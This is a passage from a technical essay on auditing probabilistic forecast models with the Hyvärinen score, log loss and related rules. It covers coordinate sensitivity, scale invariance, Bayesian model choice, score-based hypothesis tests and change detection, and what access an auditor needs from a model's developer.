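Nonlinear changes are more serious because they can reverse a ranking. Replacing y with z = f(y) turns the Fisher divergence into

½ × average of [slope of log(p/q) in y]² / f′(y)²,

so the new coordinates decide which errors count most. Suppose the logarithm of a river's flow follows N(0, 1). One forecaster predicts flows twice as large as they should be, and another has the right center but doubles the variance of the logarithm.

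| Forecast | Fisher divergence, scoring log flow | Fisher divergence, scoring flow | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flows twice as large | 0.240 | 1.78 | 0.240 |
| Variance of log flow doubled | 0.125 | 4.62 | 0.097 |

Scoring the logarithm of the flow favors the forecaster with the wrong variance, while scoring the flow itself favors the one who doubled the flows. Log loss, by contrast, gives the same ranking either way.

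Grazian and colleagues raise this as an objection. In their rejoinder, Dawid and Musio agree that log loss is essentially the only exception, and say they have no definitive guidance on choosing a transformation. *Linear Estimating Equations for Exponential Families* (2013) also warns that score matching requires care in choosing how to represent the data. In practice, an auditor can address this by fixing the coordinates before anyone submits a model. Otherwise a developer can try several and report the most flattering score.

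Comparing models is harder when they predict in a learned representation, as LeCun recommends. Dividing every coordinate of the representation by ten makes an honest forecaster's expected Hyvärinen score 100 times as negative and lowers log loss by 2.3 nats per dimension. If two developers each use their own representation, neither score can rank their models, because the models forecast different quantities. The auditor has to translate both forecasts into the same observable quantity before comparing them.

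### Easy and hard situations in one average

Even with fixed coordinates, a test usually averages over situations that differ in how predictable they are. Bolin and Wallin compared how log loss and the CRPS behave in this case, and their comparison extends to the Hyvärinen score. If a forecaster misstates the mean or standard deviation by a small fraction t of the true standard deviation σ, the loss under a smooth rule is about s × t², for some factor s. Bolin and Wallin call a rule locally scale invariant if s doesn't depend on σ, as with log loss. For the CRPS, s is proportional to σ, and for the Hyvärinen score it is proportional to 1/σ². The table gives the expected loss when the forecast is a bell curve whose mean is off by a tenth of a standard deviation.

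| Rule | σ = 0.1 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| CRPS | 0.00028 | 0.0028 |
| Hyvärinen score | 0.5 | 0.005 |

Under the Hyvärinen score, the most predictable situations dominate the average. Suppose 1% of the test cases are parked cars, whose position a model can predict to within a centimeter, and the rest are moving cars, predictable to within a meter. If the model makes the same relative error everywhere, the parked cars account for 99% of its total loss. A developer would improve the score more by refining the parked-car forecasts than by improving the moving-car forecasts, which are the ones that matter for safety.

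A common remedy is to divide a model's score by that of a reference forecaster. Bolin and Wallin warn that these skill scores are generally improper, even when the original rule is proper. A judge can instead safely multiply the scores in each situation by a weight fixed in advance. For the Hyvärinen score, a natural weight is the square of a typical error for that kind of situation.

For forecasts that consist of samples, Bolin and Wallin propose a scaled CRPS:

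S(Q, y) = avg |X − y| / avg |X − X′| + ½ log avg |X − X′|.

The scaled CRPS divides the error by the forecast's own spread, and a logarithmic term stops forecasters from lowering the penalty by overstating that spread. The rule is strictly proper and locally scale invariant. Bolin and Wallin tested it on 500 simulated series with changing volatility, each 600 values long. The scaled CRPS and log loss were almost equally good at telling the true model from one with the wrong noise level, and the ordinary CRPS was considerably worse.

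### Choosing between two models

The best-developed use of the Hyvärinen score for comparing models is in Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian compares two models by the probability each assigns to the data, averaged over its prior. If a prior is spread evenly over an infinite range, the prior's height is arbitrary, and multiplying it by 1,000 makes the evidence for that model 1,000 times as strong. *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) avoids this by replacing log loss with the Hyvärinen score.

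The result depends on how the judge divides up the data. Suppose one model assigns every reading the distribution N(0, 1), and a more flexible model uses N(θ, 1) with a flat prior on θ. If the judge scores all n readings as a single outcome, the flexible model gets the better score whenever n times the squared average reading exceeds 2. When the true mean is zero, this happens 16% of the time, however large n is. If the judge instead scores each reading given the earlier ones, the simple model's lead grows in proportion to log n if the true mean is zero, and the flexible model's lead grows in proportion to n if it is not.

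By the chain rule, log loss gives the same total whether a judge scores a whole trajectory at once or one step at a time. The Hyvärinen score can give different totals, and scoring step by step is difficult for an energy-based model of whole trajectories. To get the model's forecast for the next step, a judge has to integrate over everything that could happen afterward, which is the kind of calculation the Hyvärinen score was supposed to avoid. A model that supplies a separate energy for each next step doesn't have this problem.

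*Bayesian model comparison with the Hyvärinen score* (Shao, Jacob and colleagues, 2017) proves that step-by-step scoring eventually picks the correct model if exactly one of the two being compared is correct. The proof relies on strong assumptions, but the paper's simulations suggest that the result holds more widely. When both models are correct and one is a special case of the other, the paper only conjectures that scoring picks the simpler one.

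If both models are wrong, the two scores can rank them differently no matter how much data there is. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, the data follow N(4, 3). One model fixes the variance at 1 and fits the mean, and the other fixes the mean at 0 and fits the variance. With unlimited data, they converge to the following forecasts.

| Forecast | Fisher divergence | KL divergence | Chance of a negative outcome |
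|---|---|---|---|
| N(4, 1) | 0.667 | 0.451 | 0.003% |
| N(0, 19) | 0.140 | 0.923 | 50% |
| N(4, 3), the truth | 0 | 0 | 1% |

The Hyvärinen score ranks the forecast with the wrong center higher because it penalizes overconfidence so heavily. Neither score shows which forecast is better for a particular purpose. An insurer covering negative outcomes would go bankrupt using N(4, 1) and overcharge everyone using N(0, 19).

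Shao and colleagues also applied a discrete version of the score to real data, comparing three models of a red kangaroo population using 41 pairs of counts from 1973 to 1984. The simplest model did best under both this score and log loss. But widening one vague prior from [−10, 10] to [−100, 100] divided the usual measure of evidence for the middle model by ten, while the effect on the new score was too small to distinguish from simulation error. An auditor might value this stability, since a developer could otherwise tilt a comparison through an innocent-looking choice of prior.

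A single bad data point can also change which model scores better. Hans and Peruggia (2015), in *Comment on Article by Dawid and Musio*, simulated 100 series of 101 values and compared the true model with one whose noise variance was four times too large. The true model scored better in every series under both the Hyvärinen score and log loss. After they added 7 to one value in each series, the wrong model scored better in 50 series under the Hyvärinen score and in 10 under log loss. Under the Hyvärinen score, the altered value reduces the true model's lead by about 29 points, enough to cancel the lead expected from the rest of the series. Under log loss, it removes about 24 nats from an expected lead of about 34. Whoever supplies the test data can therefore influence the result with very little tampering. Dawid and Musio concede in their rejoinder that eliminating the normalizing constant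 may conflict with protecting against outliers.

The score did poorly in some other simulations. Grazian and colleagues found that it often failed to recognize data from a Pareto distribution when the alternative was a normal one, while the standard Bayesian comparison always succeeded. A Pareto density starts abruptly at its lowest possible value, which violates the boundary condition. *The Hyvärinen scoring rule in Gaussian linear time series models* (Columbu, Mameli and colleagues, 2019) reports that estimates based on the score lost much of their efficiency when each value depended strongly on the one before, but did well for two other kinds of series. Successive video frames are usually very similar, so the case with strong dependence may be the more relevant one for world models.

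### Tests with known error rates

An auditor may also want to know how often a procedure gives the wrong answer. *Large Deviation Analysis of Score-based Hypothesis Testing* (Diao, Banerjee and Tarokh, 2024) studies a test between two fixed densities, P₀ and P₁. For each outcome, let D be the Hyvärinen score of P₀ minus that of P₁. The auditor averages D over n outcomes and rejects P₀ if the average exceeds a threshold T.

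If P₀ is true, D averages minus the Fisher divergence between the two densities. If P₁ is true, it averages plus the divergence taken the other way around. For any T between these values, the chance of each kind of error falls exponentially as n grows. The chance of wrongly rejecting P₀ is at most e^(−nr), where

r = the largest value, over θ ≥ 0, of θT − log(average of e^(θD) under P₀).

Diao and colleagues prove that no larger r would work for large n. The auditor can estimate r by drawing samples from P₀.

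The standard alternative is the likelihood-ratio test, which uses the difference in log loss. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same false-alarm rate detects P₁ more often, so the Hyvärinen test can at best match it. The two tests perform equally well when P₀ and P₁ are normal distributions of one variable with the same variance σ², because D is then the log-likelihood ratio divided by σ².

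With several variables, the Hyvärinen test can need many more outcomes than the likelihood-ratio test. Suppose two independent quantities have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Under P₁, the mean of the first is higher by one standard deviation, and the mean of the second is higher by a tenth of its standard deviation. With T = 0, the likelihood-ratio test needs 22 outcomes to bring both error rates below 1%, and the Hyvärinen test needs 547. The Hyvärinen test gives most of the weight to the quantity with the smaller standard deviation, which here provides little evidence. For two forecasts that differ only in the weights of separate scenarios, it may need tens of millions of outcomes.

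Diao and colleagues also point out that a missing constant doesn't rule out the likelihood-ratio test. With unnormalized densities, every log-likelihood ratio is off by the same amount, log(Z₁/Z₀). The auditor can account for this by drawing samples from P₀ and setting the threshold at the level that only 1% of their unnormalized ratios exceed. This requires a sampler that mixes well. The test also only distinguishes whether the data look like P₀ or P₁. To tell which of two wrong models has the lower log loss, the auditor still needs the ratio of the constants. The Hyvärinen test is most useful when a model supplies only gradients, as many diffusion models do.

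Likelihood ratios also give a guarantee that holds however many outcomes the auditor observes. Under P₀ the average of p₁(y)/p₀(y) is 1, so the running total of the log ratio has at most a 1% chance of ever exceeding ln 100, or 4.6 nats. The Hyvärinen difference has no such threshold until the auditor finds a multiplier λ for which the average of e^(λD) under P₀ is at most 1. For the single pair of bell curves, λ is σ². In general the auditor has to estimate λ from samples, and a few rare samples can dominate the average of an exponential. If the auditor instead uses likelihood ratios with estimated normalizing constants, an error of 0.01 nats per outcome in log(Z₁/Z₀) adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 outcomes.

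Running totals can show that the data have changed since a model was trained. The standard method, CUSUM, adds up log-likelihood ratios, resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, and raises an alarm when it passes a threshold. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) uses differences in the Hyvärinen score instead. After a change, the total rises at a rate proportional to the Fisher divergence, so the alarm comes later when the divergence is small. *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) reports that estimating the normalizing constants, where possible, brings performance close to that of ordinary CUSUM.

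Newer versions need less from the model. *Diffusion-Based Hypothesis Testing and Change-Point Detection* (2025) uses the gradients that diffusion models learn. *Quickest Change Detection with Diffusion-Integrated Scores* (2026) needs only samples from before and after the kind of change the auditor wants to detect. It adds Gaussian noise to both sets, which turns each into a mixture of Gaussians with an exact Hyvärinen score. It then combines the results over many noise levels. The blurred densities are smooth, and the noisier levels should help detect changes in the weights of separate scenarios.

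### What the auditor has to receive

Each approach to the missing constant requires a different kind of access.

| What the developer supplies | What the auditor can compute | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized probabilities | log loss | proof that they add up to one |
| Energies | Hyvärinen score or a discrete ratio rule | the network itself, to check for kinks and ripples |
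| Log-density gradients | Hyvärinen score or denoising score | gradients at points the auditor chooses |
| Samples | energy score or scaled CRPS | control of the sampler and its random numbers |
| Energies and bounds on Z | a range for the log loss | the means to recompute the bounds with other proposals |

To audit a normalized model, an outsider needs more than its stated probabilities for the test outcomes, because a developer could inflate them all. With an autoregressive model, the auditor can check that the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one at each step. With a flow model, the auditor has to inspect the design, because the total probability is one only if the function is invertible and the stretching factor is correct.

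A set of gradients may not belong to any density. If it does, adding up the slope along any two paths between the same two outcomes must give the same total. An auditor who can request gradients at any point can test this. Gradients at the test outcomes alone would not show a contradiction or any kinks between those outcomes.

Samples are the easiest thing for a developer to share and also the easiest to manipulate. If a developer generates 1,000 scenarios and submits only the most plausible 50, those 50 don't represent the model's forecast. The auditor should therefore run the sampler directly. For two-sided bounds on the normalizing constant Z, the auditor needs the energy function as well as the reported interval.

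Under every approach, the developer must commit to a model before the outcomes are known, and the auditor must be able to confirm that the tested model is the one in use. If the developer answers the auditor's queries remotely, the scores cannot establish this, but a cryptographic fingerprint of the network's parameters can if it is recorded before the test and checked against the deployed system.
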